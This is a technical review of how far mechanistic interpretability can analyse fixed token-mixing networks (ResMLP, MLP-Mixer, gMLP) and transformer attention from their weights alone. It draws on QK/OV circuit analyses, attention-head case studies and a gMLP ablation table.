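Touvron and colleagues plotted the token-mixing weights of a 24-layer ResMLP. In the early layers, each patch takes information mostly from its neighbours, and the patterns for different patches look like shifted copies of one another, as in a convolution, which applies the same small filter at every position. In many layers, the pattern also stretches along the patch's own row and column. In the last seven layers, the weights spike at the patch itself and are weak and diffuse elsewhere.

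The mixing matrices were also sparser than those of the channel MLPs, measured by how many entries in each matrix were smaller than 5% of its largest entry, though none of the entries were exactly zero. In the 12-layer model, training without labels produced less sparse mixing matrices than training with labels, so their sparsity depends partly on the training method.

Touvron and colleagues also replaced the mixing matrices of the 12-layer model with 3-by-3 convolutions that keep the channels separate, and retrained it. Accuracy on ImageNet was 76.3%, compared with 76.6% for the original, so local filters are nearly sufficient for the task. The experiment doesn't show that the original matrices acted as local filters, because the rest of the network could adapt during retraining and each channel now had its own filter.

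*Pay Attention to MLPs* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2021) reports that gMLP also learned local and shifted patterns on images, with filters of irregular shape. The pattern was even more regular on text. When trained to fill in missing words, gMLP learned mixing matrices that were close to Toeplitz. In a Toeplitz matrix, the weight between two tokens depends only on how far apart they are and in which direction, so an exact one for 128 tokens contains 255 different numbers instead of 16,384.

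The team then forced the matrices to be exactly Toeplitz and found that this didn't affect quality. This is better evidence than a picture because it shows that the model doesn't need the small departures from the pattern. Some of the resulting filters use later tokens, some use earlier ones and some use both. However, these matrices are only part of gMLP's mixing, because the gate multiplies their output by another signal.

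The filters in MLP-Mixer are harder to describe. Tolstikhin and colleagues plotted the incoming weights of the hidden units in the first three token-mixing MLPs of a base-size model. Some units covered the whole image and others a smaller region, and many came in pairs with opposite signs. The researchers saw no clear structure in deeper layers, and reported that the units' structure depends on the training settings.

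In their survey, Liu and colleagues compared these Mixer and ResMLP pictures and judged MLPs hard to interpret. They called the weights "vastly different" despite the similar architectures, which made them doubt that such networks learn generic visual features. They did find some order, since shallow layers behave much like convolutions and Mixer has more local units when it trains on more data. But they could not tell whether the disorder in deep layers comes from too little training data or is how such networks work.

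The comparison is less damaging than it looks, because the pictures show different sets of weights and the two models were trained on different data. A ResMLP picture shows a complete row of a mixing matrix, while a Mixer picture shows only the input weights of one hidden unit. It leaves out the unit's output weights, and a patch's new value combines 384 such units. The survey's broader criticism is stronger, since even the clearest of these pictures explains only part of what a layer does.

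### What a picture of a filter leaves out

A filter shows where a patch gets its information but not which information matters. ResMLP applies the same matrix to every channel, apart from a scale factor, so a channel that responds to fur and one that responds to edges are spread across the image in the same pattern. A channel MLP makes the selection later by responding to some combinations of channels and not others. If a row of M shows that a patch takes information from its left neighbour, the network might be using it to continue a line, compare two colours or smooth out noise. An attention head's weights show more about what is selected than a shared mixing matrix does, because its OV circuit specifies which directions it copies.

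Tolstikhin and colleagues tried giving each channel its own token-mixing MLP and saw no noticeable improvement. Separate token mixing for each channel seems unnecessary in Mixer, which leaves even more of the explanation to the channel MLPs.

Interpreting pictures of the filters also requires knowing how the patches are arranged. In another experiment, Tolstikhin and colleagues shuffled the patches, and the pixels within each patch, the same way in every training image. Mixer learned equally well. Its filters would now look scrambled when drawn on the usual grid, and an analyst who didn't know about the shuffling might conclude that they had no structure. The arrangement is normally known for images and text, so this is a small obstacle in practice, but it shows that a filter can look meaningless and still function the same way.

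Cazenavette, Julin and Lucey (2025), in *Rethinking the Role of Spatial Mixing*, raise a more serious problem. They separated the spatial filters from the channel mixing in two convolutional image networks, ResNet and ConvMixer. When they left the spatial filters at their random starting values and trained only the channel mixing, accuracy came close to that of the fully trained networks, including on ImageNet. In ResNet, the gap closed as they added channels. Training only the spatial filters gave much lower accuracy. The random filters would look like noise if plotted, so their shape explains little about why these networks classify images correctly.

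The filters still had to differ. Accuracy fell sharply when every channel used the same nine random filters, fell further with filters that average a neighbourhood, and collapsed with filters that pass on only the centre pixel. *Convolutional Initialization for Data-Efficient Vision Transformers* (2024) reports a similar result for ConvMixer, where filters that each copy one randomly chosen neighbour did about as well as trained ones. The paper attributes this to linear independence, because channel mixing can combine filters that are different enough into whatever filter is needed.

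Under this explanation, the result applies less well to ResMLP and MLP-Mixer, which share one set of spatial weights among all channels. The drop that Cazenavette and colleagues saw when channels shared their filters suggests that random mixing would hurt those networks more. Random mixing also seems to work less well in language models. In the FNet experiments, models with random mixing matrices scored about 20 points lower on GLUE than models with trained ones. So the trained matrices in a fixed mixer probably matter, but their appearance is weak evidence of what they contribute.

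To explain a behaviour, an analyst would have to follow particular features through the filters and the channel MLPs, as circuit studies do. *Weight-based Decomposition* credits Cammarata and colleagues with extracting curve features from the weights of a convolutional network, whose spatial mixing is also fixed, and describing how the network builds complex features from simpler ones. Nobody appears to have published a similar study of MLP-Mixer or ResMLP. Hayase and Karakida remark that there have been few attempts of any kind to understand Mixer's internal mechanisms, and the work they cite concerns its performance and training objective.

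*Transformer and Mixer Features* comes closest among studies of individual neurons. It starts with an image of random noise and adjusts it step by step until a chosen neuron responds strongly. In a vision transformer, a neuron belonging to one patch usually responds to that patch's part of the image. In an MLP-Mixer, even by the fourth block, such a neuron often responds to the whole image or to a region elsewhere. This is consistent with filters that reach across the image, but the method runs the network on inputs and doesn't trace which weights produce the response.

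### Recovering the input from a hidden layer

The most extensive work on the internals of fixed mixers in language also relies on activations. *Masked Mixers for Language Generation and Retrieval* (Badger, 2024) adapts Mixer to predict the next token. A masked mixer replaces the two-layer token-mixing MLP with a single matrix and no activation function, so its token mixing is linear, like ResMLP's. Half of the matrix is set to zero so that no token receives information from later tokens. Badger chose a single matrix because it trained more efficiently than the two-layer version and passed more information between tokens.

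The main experiment tests how much of a text can be recovered from the last hidden layer. Badger ran a text through the model and stored the hidden values. He then adjusted random token vectors over 500 steps until they produced nearly the same hidden values, and converted them back into words. Untrained masked mixers returned the input almost perfectly, while transformers returned little of it. The larger mixers kept this ability after training on short children's stories. The difference between mixers and transformers narrowed considerably with more training, and the mixers recovered less when the texts were longer.

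Recovering the input is also much harder from the last token's hidden values alone. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (Badger, 2026) trained a second network to reconstruct up to 512 tokens from that one vector. The network identified 5.5% of the tokens for a masked mixer trained to predict the next word and 5.0% for a transformer, compared with 4.7% for untrained models of either kind. When the models were trained to reproduce their input instead, the mixer reached 91.8% and the transformer 43.3%. So a masked mixer can store far more of a text in one vector, but training it to predict the next word does little to encourage this.

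These results measure how much information the hidden values contain, which requires running the model. They don't show what the model does with that information or which weights matter. Whether the mixing step itself loses information can be read directly from the weights. With the residual connection, and leaving out normalisation, the step multiplies each channel by I + M. Because M is triangular, the step loses no information unless a diagonal entry of M is exactly −1. This holds for every possible input, but the next channel MLP can still discard information that the mixing step preserved.

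## How far attention's input dependence blocks weight-based analysis

In a fixed mixer, the weights show how much each position takes from every other, although the channel MLPs limit what an analyst can conclude from that. A transformer's weights don't include these numbers, but they include the matrices that compute them from the input. If those matrices are enough for weight-based analysis, premise 3 of the argument for fixed mixing is too strong.

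### The rule for choosing routes

Write $x_i$ and $x_j$ for the vectors at positions i and j. Before the softmax, a head gives the pair the attention score

$$s_{ij} = x_i\,G\,x_j^{\top}, \qquad G = W_QW_K^{\top}$$

Position i receives information (the query side) and position j supplies it (the key side). G, which many papers write as $W_{QK}$, is the same for every input. The score is bilinear, meaning that it is linear in each vector when the other stays constant. Suppose both vectors are sums of features, $x_i = \sum_a u_af_a$ and $x_j = \sum_b v_bf_b$, where each f is a direction and u and v are activations. Multiplying out gives

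$$s_{ij} = \sum_{a,b} u_a\,v_b\,(f_a\,G\,f_b^{\top})$$

Unlike the activations, the numbers in brackets don't change with the input, and anyone who knows the feature directions can compute them from the weights.

For example, suppose the bracket is 3 for a first-name feature on the query side and a feature for titles such as "Aunt" on the key side, and all other brackets are zero. If the features have activation 1 wherever they occur, a first name gives every title a score of 3 and every other word a score of 0. The weights show this rule for connecting positions, which covers even sentences nobody has tested, but they don't show which positions the head will connect in a particular sentence. Many models also rotate the queries and keys by an amount that depends on position, which replaces the single G with one constant matrix for each distance between two tokens.

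The softmax makes the rule harder to use. It turns the scores into shares:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{s_{ik}}}$$

The ratio of position i's attention weights on positions j and k, $A_{ij}/A_{ik} = e^{s_{ij}-s_{ik}}$, depends only on the vectors at those three positions. In the example, a title always gets about 20 times as much attention as any other word. But its share of the total depends on the rest of the text, falling from about 95% with one other word to about 17% with 100.

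### Reading a one-layer model as tables

Elhage and colleagues applied this algebra to transformers with one attention layer and no MLPs. In such a model, each token's vector comes straight from an embedding matrix E, which has one row per vocabulary item, so the vocabulary serves as a ready-made list of features. Another matrix, U, turns the final vectors into scores for every possible next token. Leaving out position, each head comes down to two tables:

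$$E\,G\,E^{\top} \qquad \text{and} \qquad E\,W_VW_O\,U$$

The left-hand table comes from the QK circuit and gives the attention score for every pair of current and earlier tokens. The right-hand table comes from the OV circuit and shows how attending to a token changes the score of every possible next token. Together, the tables list what the researchers call skip-trigrams, each made up of an earlier token, the current token and a prediction, as in "keep … in mind".

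In most of the heads, attending to a token made the same token more likely to come next. This copying gives an OV table positive eigenvalues, which roughly means that groups of tokens raise their own scores. Ten of the 12 heads in one model showed this clearly. Some table entries also explain specific behaviour. A tokenizer usually stores "Ralph" with the space before it as one token, but splits the name into "R" and "alph" when there is no space. Some heads attend from "R" back to the whole name and then predict "alph".

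The tables can also be used to predict mistakes. If a single head makes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely, it must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because the OV table does not depend on the current token. Elhage and colleagues found many such errors in the weights without knowing any routes in advance, which counts against premise 3.

They also pointed out the limits of the tables. With a vocabulary of about 50,000, each table has around 2.5 billion entries. A zero may mean only that another head already does the job. Scores in different rows of the QK table are not comparable, because adding the same number to a whole row leaves the attention unchanged. They compared their understanding of these models to understanding a giant linear regression, where the algorithm is clear but there is far too much to hold in one's head.

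The OV half of the approach has carried over to large language models. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) projects attention heads' parameters onto the vocabulary to work out what the heads do without training anything or running the model.

### Competition between positions

The strongest objection to skip-trigram tables is that they treat each entry as independent. Each row of attention sums to one, so when one token gets more attention, the others get less.

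Consider a language with only four strings, ACQT, ADQF, BCQF and BDQT. The last letter depends on the first two together, and either of them alone leaves T and F equally likely. If skip-trigrams acted independently, the evidence at Q for T over F would be a number p that depends on the first letter plus a number q that depends on the second. The four strings require

$$p_A+q_C>0, \quad p_B+q_D>0, \quad p_A+q_D<0, \quad p_B+q_C<0$$

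This is impossible, because the two positive sums and the two negative sums have the same total.

One attention layer with two heads can still solve the task. One head, attending from Q, gives B a very high score, A a very low score, and C and D equal scores in between. It writes nothing when it attends to B, but after A it attends to C or D and correctly predicts T from C and F from D. The other head reverses the roles of A and B, so it writes nothing after A and predicts F from C and T from D after B. The first head's OV table has an entry linking C to T, but this entry has no effect when B is present.

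A head in a real language model could work the same way. It might suggest related nouns in news articles but switch off in computer code, where it would attend strongly to programming keywords and write nothing from them. Its entries for nouns would look the same in either case.

The weights still contain the whole rule, and someone with both tables and the positional terms could compute the output for any string. But the objection does rule out reading the entries one at a time. To know which entries matter, an analyst also has to know which tokens tend to occur together in text.

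Analysts can partly work around this for some heads. The softmax denominator is a sum over many positions, so it varies little between passages of a similar kind if a head spreads its attention widely and its scores depend only weakly on content. Six heads in the first layer of GPT-2 Small meet these conditions well enough that an analyst can measure their denominators on one sample text and then treat them as constants. Their combined output then becomes a weighted sum of contributions from single tokens, and the model's weights determine those contributions.

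Of the 3,072 neurons in the first MLP, this method picks out about 100 that respond to the general character of the preceding text. One of them distinguishes Commonwealth from American English. Tokens such as "favour", "Labour" and "centre" raise its value, while "color", "center" and "program" lower it. The method isn't purely weight-based, because it needs a sample text. It also doesn't suit heads that attend mostly to a few tokens, because a single token with a high attention score can change the softmax denominator by a large factor.

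In a small enough model, the softmax can be handled directly in a proof. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) reverse-engineered the weights of small transformers that find the largest of K numbers, then used what they learned to prove lower bounds on the models' accuracy. They checked the approach on models trained from 151 random starting points. A better understanding of a model's mechanism gave tighter bounds. The main difficulty was that small, unstructured errors compound through the proof. These bounds are the clearest counterexample to premise 3, since they hold even though attention routes information differently for each input, but the task is a toy one.

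### Deeper models and frozen patterns

In a deeper model, a head reads vectors that earlier heads have changed. If an earlier head changes only the information that a later head copies, the two attention matrices multiply together, much as $M_2M_1$ did for fixed mixing. But an earlier head can also change the later head's queries or keys, and so change where the later head attends, which can't happen with a fixed mixer.

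Induction heads need input-dependent attention. When a token appears for a second time, an induction head attends to the token that followed it the first time and predicts that this token will follow again. This requires an earlier head to mark each token with the identity of the one before it, so that the induction head's QK circuit can match the mark to the current token. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) explains how this appears in the weights. The earlier head's OV matrix turns a feature X into the feature "the previous token was X", and the induction head's QK matrix pairs that feature with X at the current token. The product of the two matrices should therefore link each feature X mainly to itself, which gives the product mostly positive eigenvalues. Elhage and colleagues relied on eigenvalues in 2021 because they could not extract the features themselves.

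Researchers studying larger models often avoid analysing the QK circuit by freezing the attention patterns at their values from one run. The transformer then becomes a fixed mixer for that prompt, with A in place of M. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses this method with transcoders and also freezes the normalisation. This leaves no nonlinearity, so the direct effect of one feature on another can be calculated exactly, but the calculation leaves out any effect a feature has on the attention patterns.

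Kamath and colleagues explain why their team at Anthropic became dissatisfied with this approach. The team's attribution graphs trace how features influence one another on a single prompt, and freezing the patterns kept these influences linear. But the graphs were useless for many prompts. In one example, Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku reads a sentence about visiting Aunt Sally, then a second sentence that breaks off after "Aunt", and continues with "Sally". The graph showed a strong connection from the earlier "Sally" to the prediction, but not why the model had attended to that word rather than another.

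Multi-token transcoders also leave attention patterns unexplained. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained them on an 18-layer transformer. Each feature reads a property of one token, moves it along a fixed combination of the original heads' attention patterns, and writes the result at the destination. Many of the 100,000 features were easy to interpret. One attended to surprising items, such as a few 2's in a long list of 1's. But because the method takes its attention patterns from the original model, it can show what moves and where it goes but not why the heads attend there.

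### QK attributions

Kamath and colleagues filled the gap by returning to the bilinear formula. They trained sparse autoencoders, which rewrite each vector as a sum of a few features plus an error, and multiplied the score out into pairs of features. Each term in this "QK attribution" is one query feature's activation times one key feature's activation times a constant from the weights. They also calculated how much each head contributes to a connection between a source feature s at position j and a target feature t at position i:

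$$a_s\,a_t\,A_{ij}\,(f_s\,W_VW_O \cdot f_t)$$

They did this only for features in adjacent layers, because the number of paths through attention heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between the features.

For the Aunt Sally prompt, the heads that carried "Sally" forward seemed to combine two simple rules: attend to any name, and attend to the name of an aunt or uncle. To test this, the researchers took the most responsible heads, roughly 3–10% of the total, and removed the "name of aunt/uncle" feature from the "Sally" token, but only in the input to those heads' QK circuits. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names instead.

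They also traced how the "Sally" token got the aunt feature. Another set of heads attended from first names to the titles before them, much as in the worked example above, and copied the information that the previous word was "Aunt".

The multiple-choice case is more informative because the choice depends on knowledge. The prompt was a question about the year World War II ended, with 1945 as option B. The important heads generally tended to attend to tokens with a "correct answer" feature, and did so more strongly when the context called for a multiple-choice answer. When the researchers weakened this feature on option B's tokens and added it to those of option A or C, the model's answer changed accordingly. However, they couldn't fully explain how the model had recognised 1945 as correct, because the autoencoders' errors hid the relevant inputs from other tokens.

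In a third example, the mechanism was partly visible in the weights. When asked whether a banana is yellow, the model used one group of heads that attended when a property matched its object and another that attended when it didn't. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the queries of these heads changed the answer from yes to no. The same heads also responded to whether a sum such as 18 + 5 = 23 was correct. The eigenvalues of G, which can be computed without an input or a list of features, were mostly positive in the matching heads and mostly negative in the mismatching heads.

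QK attributions explain attention scores but not attention patterns. A position may get the most attention because the other positions have low scores, and the researchers still had to look for such effects by hand. They also needed to change many heads at once, possibly because later heads compensate when an earlier one stops attending. When they froze the other heads' attention patterns, they needed fewer than half as many changes.

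*Decomposing the QK circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning* points out that differences among low scores barely affect attention, because the softmax gives all of them weights near zero. If a method is designed to explain all the variation in the scores, much of what it explains can therefore be irrelevant to attention.

### Single heads across many texts

An explanation that works for one prompt may misdescribe an attention head. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for examining a head's behaviour over a large body of text and applies it to Claude Haiku 3.5. One head attended from the second part of "gleam" to the line break after "dream". The QK attributions showed that the head was matching the vowel sound, while its OV circuit copied, as in ordinary induction.

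Another head, already known to help the model track line width, also joined the parts of long words and of years. The tokenizer splits 1776 into "1" and "776", and the head attends from "776" back to "1". Based on the attributions, it appeared to do this for every year from 1000 to 1999. When the researchers tried all the years, it attended strongly only up to 1986. The feature labels had made the rule look simpler than it was, and the researchers found the error only by running the model.

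Luger and colleagues also examined the multiple-choice head in ordinary text, where it helps the model repeat something from earlier, for instance when classifying sentiment or writing dialogue. The features it attends to in these cases are nearly unrelated in the residual stream, but the head's key weights map them close together. This weight-based finding is useful because it suggests that what looked like several behaviours may be one. Their best guess is that the head has a single function, but they had no description of it precise enough to test.

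They understood a fourth head only in part. Each of 185 sentences listed five cities as belonging to one country, but one of the five was foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended from the country to the foreign city more than to any of the others. The weights produce this preference. The mean cosine similarity between a country's vector and those of its own cities is 0.17 in the residual stream and −0.47 after the query and key projections.

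In ordinary text, the same head was much harder to interpret. In a passage about Zambia, it attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to an unrelated "a". An earlier head had written Zambian features at that position, so the word itself didn't show what the head was reading. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced the attention to "a" from 0.87 to 0.08.

All four cases involve one query and one key at a time. A head could implement the rule "attend to A if it is present, otherwise to B" just by giving A a higher score, and Luger and colleagues note that their method would miss such a rule. The skip-trigram objection was about the same gap.

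### Computations spread over several heads

A single head is often the wrong unit to study. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs* (2024) estimates that at least 90% of the heads in GPT-2 Small have several unrelated roles. One role may also involve several heads. When Jermyn and colleagues restricted each feature of a multi-token transcoder to one head, the transcoder usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy.

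Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, split the weight matrices of a four-layer, 67-million-parameter language model into simple parts instead of treating heads as units. Each part reads one direction and writes one direction, and they trained the split so that only a few parts matter on any input. In one attention layer, they found 15 active parts in $W_Q$ and 48 in $W_K$. The interaction between a query part and a key part is then a constant for each head and each distance between tokens.

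One pair of parts interacted most strongly at short distances, and did so in several heads at once. When the researchers removed the query part, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in all the heads that had attended strongly to them. The researchers first located this routing mechanism in the weights and then confirmed it by experiment.

Even their "static" measure uses some data. The weights alone don't show whether a part's activation is usually positive or negative, so the researchers took the sign from its activations on text. They also had to rescale the measure before comparing heads, because each head has its own softmax.

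A month later, Luger and colleagues said they knew of no confirmed case of an attention feature spread over several heads in a real language model. They were looking for a behaviour that is hard to interpret in any single head and clear only when several are viewed together. Attention to the previous token doesn't meet that standard, since one head in Bushnaq and colleagues' model already does it recognisably alone.

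### Separating the obstacles

Softmax causes the competition between positions. If a head used its scores directly, as some polynomial forms of attention do, the contribution of one pair of tokens would not depend on the rest of the text. The routes would still change with every input, but the weights would give the coefficients of the whole calculation. So this difficulty comes from softmax rather than from input dependence in general.

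One-layer models were readable because the vocabulary supplied the features. Deeper layers lack such readable features whether or not the mixing is fixed, so analysts have to extract features by training on data, and the results contain errors and misleading labels. *attention feature tables in gemma 2 residual streams* shows how much depends on feature extraction. It computes QK and OV tables for about 16,000 features in one layer of Gemma 2 2B, a Google language model, without running the model. Many OV entries made sense, such as a link from scientific research to verbs for completed actions. The QK entries were generally harder to interpret, and many feature labels were poor.

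Analyzing a fixed mixer requires finding the same features, because knowing how much one position takes from another doesn't help identify the meaningful directions that components read and write. Nobody seems to have traced features through a trained ResMLP or MLP-Mixer, so there is no evidence that they are easier to find there than in a transformer.

Input dependence itself adds a second set of constants to analyze, the QK interactions, and in deeper layers these act on vectors that earlier attention has changed. Luger and colleagues used 10 million features, which makes 100 trillion possible query-key pairs for each head. A ResMLP layer has 38,416 mixing weights, whatever the number of features. The pairs may also be hard to simplify. Jermyn and colleagues tried to reproduce attention patterns from pairs in which each side depends on a single direction, but could not do so well with a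 reasonable number of pairs. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) had more success with groups of directions, which they matched to categories of meaning in large language models. But they say that the field lacks tools to explain why a model attends to a particular token.

Premise 2 therefore holds, but premise 3 is false as worded, because researchers have analysed attention from its weights without knowing the routes in advance. Their analyses produce conditional rules about features, whereas ResMLP's mixing weights are constants that don't change with the content. If a network built from ResMLP layers has to pick the correct answer out of three, it must therefore do so in its channel MLPs, which can't be broken down into a simple sum over pairs of features the way an attention score can.

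## How the gate in gMLP brings input dependence back

In ResMLP, any selection between tokens happens in the channel MLPs, while in gMLP part of it happens during mixing. gMLP stores its mixing matrix as a parameter, as ResMLP does, but then multiplies the mixed signal elementwise by an unmixed one. Descriptions of gMLP as a fixed mixer, such as the one in *Manifold Projection and Iterative Autoencoder Refinement for Masked Language Modeling*, are correct for the stored matrix, but the effective coefficients connecting the positions change with every input.

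### The block step by step

gMLP has no separate blocks for token mixing and channel mixing. In *Pay Attention to MLPs*, Liu and colleagues built it as a stack of identical blocks, each of which is a channel MLP with one extra operation in the middle. The language model they used to compare versions of the block has 36 blocks and 512 channels and reads up to 128 tokens. Each block works as follows:

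1. It normalises each token's vector.
2. It expands the 512 channels to 3,072 with a trained matrix U and applies GELU to every number, which gives Z = GELU(XU).
3. It splits the channels of Z into two halves of 1,536 channels each, $Z_1$ and $Z_2$.
4. It normalises $Z_2$, multiplies it from the left by a trained 128 by 128 matrix W, and adds a trained number $b_i$ at each position i. All channels share the same W.
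5. It multiplies the result elementwise by $Z_1$.
6. It maps the 1,536 channels back to 512 with a trained matrix V and adds the output to the residual stream.

Steps 3 to 5 make up the spatial gating unit. Leaving out the normalisation, the unit computes

$$s(Z) = Z_1 \odot (W Z_2 + b)$$

where ⊙ stands for elementwise multiplication. Nothing else in the block passes information between tokens. Before training, W is close to zero and every $b_i$ is 1, so the bracket is close to 1 and the block behaves like an ordinary channel MLP. Mixing between tokens develops only as W moves away from zero.

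Liu and colleagues call the bracketed term the gate because it controls how much of a token's own content passes. Since multiplication is symmetric, either factor can be treated as the gate. $Z_1$ is the more useful choice when tracing a signal from one position to another, because it controls how much of the mixture gets in.

### What the input changes and what it leaves alone

For a single position i and channel c, the formula becomes

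$$s_{ic} = z^{(1)}_{ic}\Bigl(\sum_j W_{ij}\,z^{(2)}_{jc} + b_i\Bigr)$$

The coefficient from position j to position i in channel c is therefore

$$z^{(1)}_{ic}\,W_{ij}$$

W is stored in the parameter file, but $z^{(1)}_{ic}$, which multiplies its output, depends on the token at position i. When $z^{(1)}_{ic}$ is 0, nothing from other positions enters channel c at position i, and when it is 3, everything enters at three times the stored weight. Because GELU acts before the split, $z^{(1)}_{ic}$ has no upper limit but never falls below about −0.17. The gate can therefore block or amplify a signal, but if it reverses the signal's sign, it also shrinks the signal to at most about 17% of its size.

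The ratio between two source positions j and k does not involve the gate at all:

$$\frac{z^{(1)}_{ic}\,W_{ij}}{z^{(1)}_{ic}\,W_{ik}} = \frac{W_{ij}}{W_{ik}}$$

If W gives the previous token twice the weight of the token before that, this ratio is the same for every sentence and every channel. In attention, the ratio between the weights on positions j and k is $e^{s_{ij}-s_{ik}}$, which depends on the tokens at i, j and k. So in gMLP the input changes how much a position takes in, while in attention it also changes which positions contribute most.

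Normalisation makes the mixing inside the gate slightly input-dependent. In *VeloxNet*, Ferdaus, Ioup and colleagues (2026) write the gate as W·LayerNorm($Z_2$) + b. As in MLP-Mixer, LayerNorm rescales each source token before the mixing, using the same factor for every destination.

In matrix form, gMLP's effective mixing matrix for channel c is $D_c(X)\,W$, where $D_c(X)$ is a diagonal matrix with column c of $Z_1$ on its diagonal. This scales each row of the trained matrix $W$ by a single number, so the proportions between source positions within a row stay fixed. The input can change those proportions in MLP-Mixer, whose effective matrix was $W_2\,D_c(X)\,W_1$, because the input-dependent factor sits between two trained matrices.

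With 128 tokens and 1,536 gated channels, each gMLP block has 196,608 input-dependent factors, which happens to equal the number of attention weights in a BERT layer with 12 heads (12 × 128 × 128). Each attention weight applies to one pair of positions and all the channels of a head, while each gMLP factor applies to one position and one channel, across all source positions.

This makes gMLP a kind of mirror image of attention for someone reading the weights. Suppose that $Z_2$ at position j contains a signal of strength z along the direction d, and that a later component reads the unit's output at position i along the direction e. The signal arrives with strength

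$$z \cdot W_{ij} \cdot \sum_c d_c\,e_c\,z^{(1)}_{ic}$$

For an attention head, the corresponding expression was $z \cdot A_{ij}(X) \cdot (d\,W_VW_O \cdot e)$. The head's weights determine which information can move, but the positions it moves between depend on the input. In gMLP, the weights set the relative strength of the routes between positions, and the input affects which information gets through.

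The weights contain the rule for what the gate lets through. Each of the 1,536 gated channels uses two columns of U and one row of V. One column produces $z^{(1)}_{ic}$, which determines which destination tokens open the channel. The other produces $z^{(2)}_{jc}$, which determines what the channel picks up from the source tokens. The channel writes its result in the direction given by the row of V. An analyst could therefore describe a channel as a conditional rule, much like the rules that QK circuits produce. The rule for which positions to read from would be simpler, since it is just a row of W, but GELU complicates the description because it acts on both columns' outputs before the multiplication.

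### The same weights on different inputs

In an example with a three-word input and a single channel, $z^{(2)}$ is 5 for "river" and 0 for every other word, while $z^{(1)}$ is 2 for "bank" and 0 for "train". The third row of W is (0.4, 0.2, 0), and $b_3$ is 1.

If the first word is "river" and the third is "bank", the output at position 3 is

$$2 \times (1 + 0.4 \times 5) = 6$$

Without "river" the output would be 2, so the other 4 comes from position 1. If the third word is "train" instead, the output is 0 × (1 + 0.4 × 5) = 0. The word "river" is still there and the weights are the same, but it no longer affects the output at position 3.

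If "river" moves to the second position and "bank" returns to the third, the output is 2 × (1 + 0.2 × 5) = 4, so "river" contributes half as much as before. The channel can't compensate for the move, because the gate multiplies the contributions of both positions by the same factor, 2. An attention head can give "river" most of the attention at any position, because it can score the word by its content.

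### Second-order and third-order interactions

Liu and colleagues compare their gate with attention by counting how many input values each term of the output multiplies together. ResMLP's mixing is first-order, since every term is a constant times one input value. The gating unit produces terms such as $z^{(1)}_{ic}z^{(2)}_{jc}$, which are second-order. Attention without its softmax is third-order, because each term multiplies one entry from a query vector, one from a key vector and one from a value vector.

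*A Theoretical Study of (Hyper) Self-Attention through the Lens of Interactions* (2025) writes the attention score between tokens i and j as a sum of products $C_{\alpha\beta}X_{i\alpha}X_{j\beta}$, where C plays the role of $W_QW_K^{\top}$. Each product contains two input factors, and multiplying the score by a linear function of token j adds a third. The paper also defines HyperAttention, a generalisation whose scores compare more than two tokens at once. With three tokens, each score has three input factors and each value has two, so the output is fifth-order.

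The missing factor in gMLP has a concrete meaning. After the matrix V, output channel k at position i contains the sum

$$\sum_j W_{ij} \sum_c V_{ck}\,z^{(1)}_{ic}\,z^{(2)}_{jc}$$

The inner sum compares token i with token j, much as an attention score does. Attention uses the comparison to set how much of token j to copy, whereas gMLP outputs the result directly. Without the GELU, a single block can detect that "river" occurs near "bank", but it can't use the match to retrieve some other property of the matching token.

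A second block can supply the missing factor. The first block multiplies two properties of token j, and the second mixes these products across positions and multiplies the result by a property of token i, which yields third-order terms like those of attention. *Gated recurrent neural networks discover attention* (2023) uses the same arrangement to relate recurrent networks to attention, with one layer's gate acting before a fixed linear recurrence and the next layer's gate after it. But imitating an attention head with 64-dimensional keys and values would take a separate channel for each of the 64 × 64 = 4,096 products, and a gMLP block has only 1,536.

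The order grows quickly with depth. If we ignore GELU and normalisation, each gMLP block can double it, so L blocks reach order $2^L$, and 36 blocks reach about 69 billion. Twelve attention layers reach $3^{12}$, or 531,441. Cheng, Chrysos and colleagues (2024) count order the same way in *Multilinear Operator Networks*, for an image network built from multiplicative layers. Each block has two such layers and is fourth-order, so N blocks reach order $4^N$, and they use more than ten blocks. We can therefore infer little about what a deep network can compute from the difference between second and third order.

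Stacking also removes the fixed ratio between sources. Suppose position 3 takes information only from position 1, position 4 only from position 2, and in the next block position 5 takes equal amounts from positions 3 and 4. Whether position 5 receives the signal from position 1 or position 2 then depends on which gates the words at positions 3 and 4 open. In a stack of ResMLP mixing steps, the product of the stored matrices would determine this in advance. In gMLP, an analyst can use the weights to list the possible paths, but needs the activations, or a rule for when each gate opens, to know which paths carry a signal.

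### The 2021 ablation

Liu and colleagues tested how much the multiplication matters by changing only the operation in the middle of the block. They trained each model to fill in missing words and measured its perplexity on new text. A perplexity of 4 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words, so lower is better. Repeated runs differed by about 0.01 in perplexity.

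| Model | Mixing coefficients, apart from normalisation | Perplexity | Parameters (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT with attention based on positions only | Fixed | 5.64 | 96 |
| MLP-Mixer | Input-dependent through GELU | 5.34 | 112 |
| gMLP, linear: $WZ + b$ | Fixed | 5.14 | 92 |
| gMLP, additive: $Z + (WZ + b)$ | Fixed | 4.97 | 92 |
| gMLP, multiplicative: $Z \odot (WZ + b)$ | Input-dependent | 4.53 | 92 |
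| gMLP, split: $Z_1 \odot (WZ_2 + b)$ | Input-dependent | 4.35 | 102 |
| BERT | Input-dependent | 4.37 | 110 |
| BERT with relative positions | Input-dependent | 4.26 | 110 |

The linear version's perplexity was 0.88 higher than the better BERT's. Adding the unmixed signal closed 0.17 of that gap and kept the mixing fixed, since it only replaces W with I + W. Multiplying instead of adding closed another 0.44 with the same number of parameters. Splitting the channels closed 0.18 more but added 10 million parameters. The largest improvement thus came from multiplication, which made the mixing depend on the input. Similarly, the better BERT's perplexity rose from 4.26 to 5.64 when the researchers removed everything that depended on content from its attention scores.

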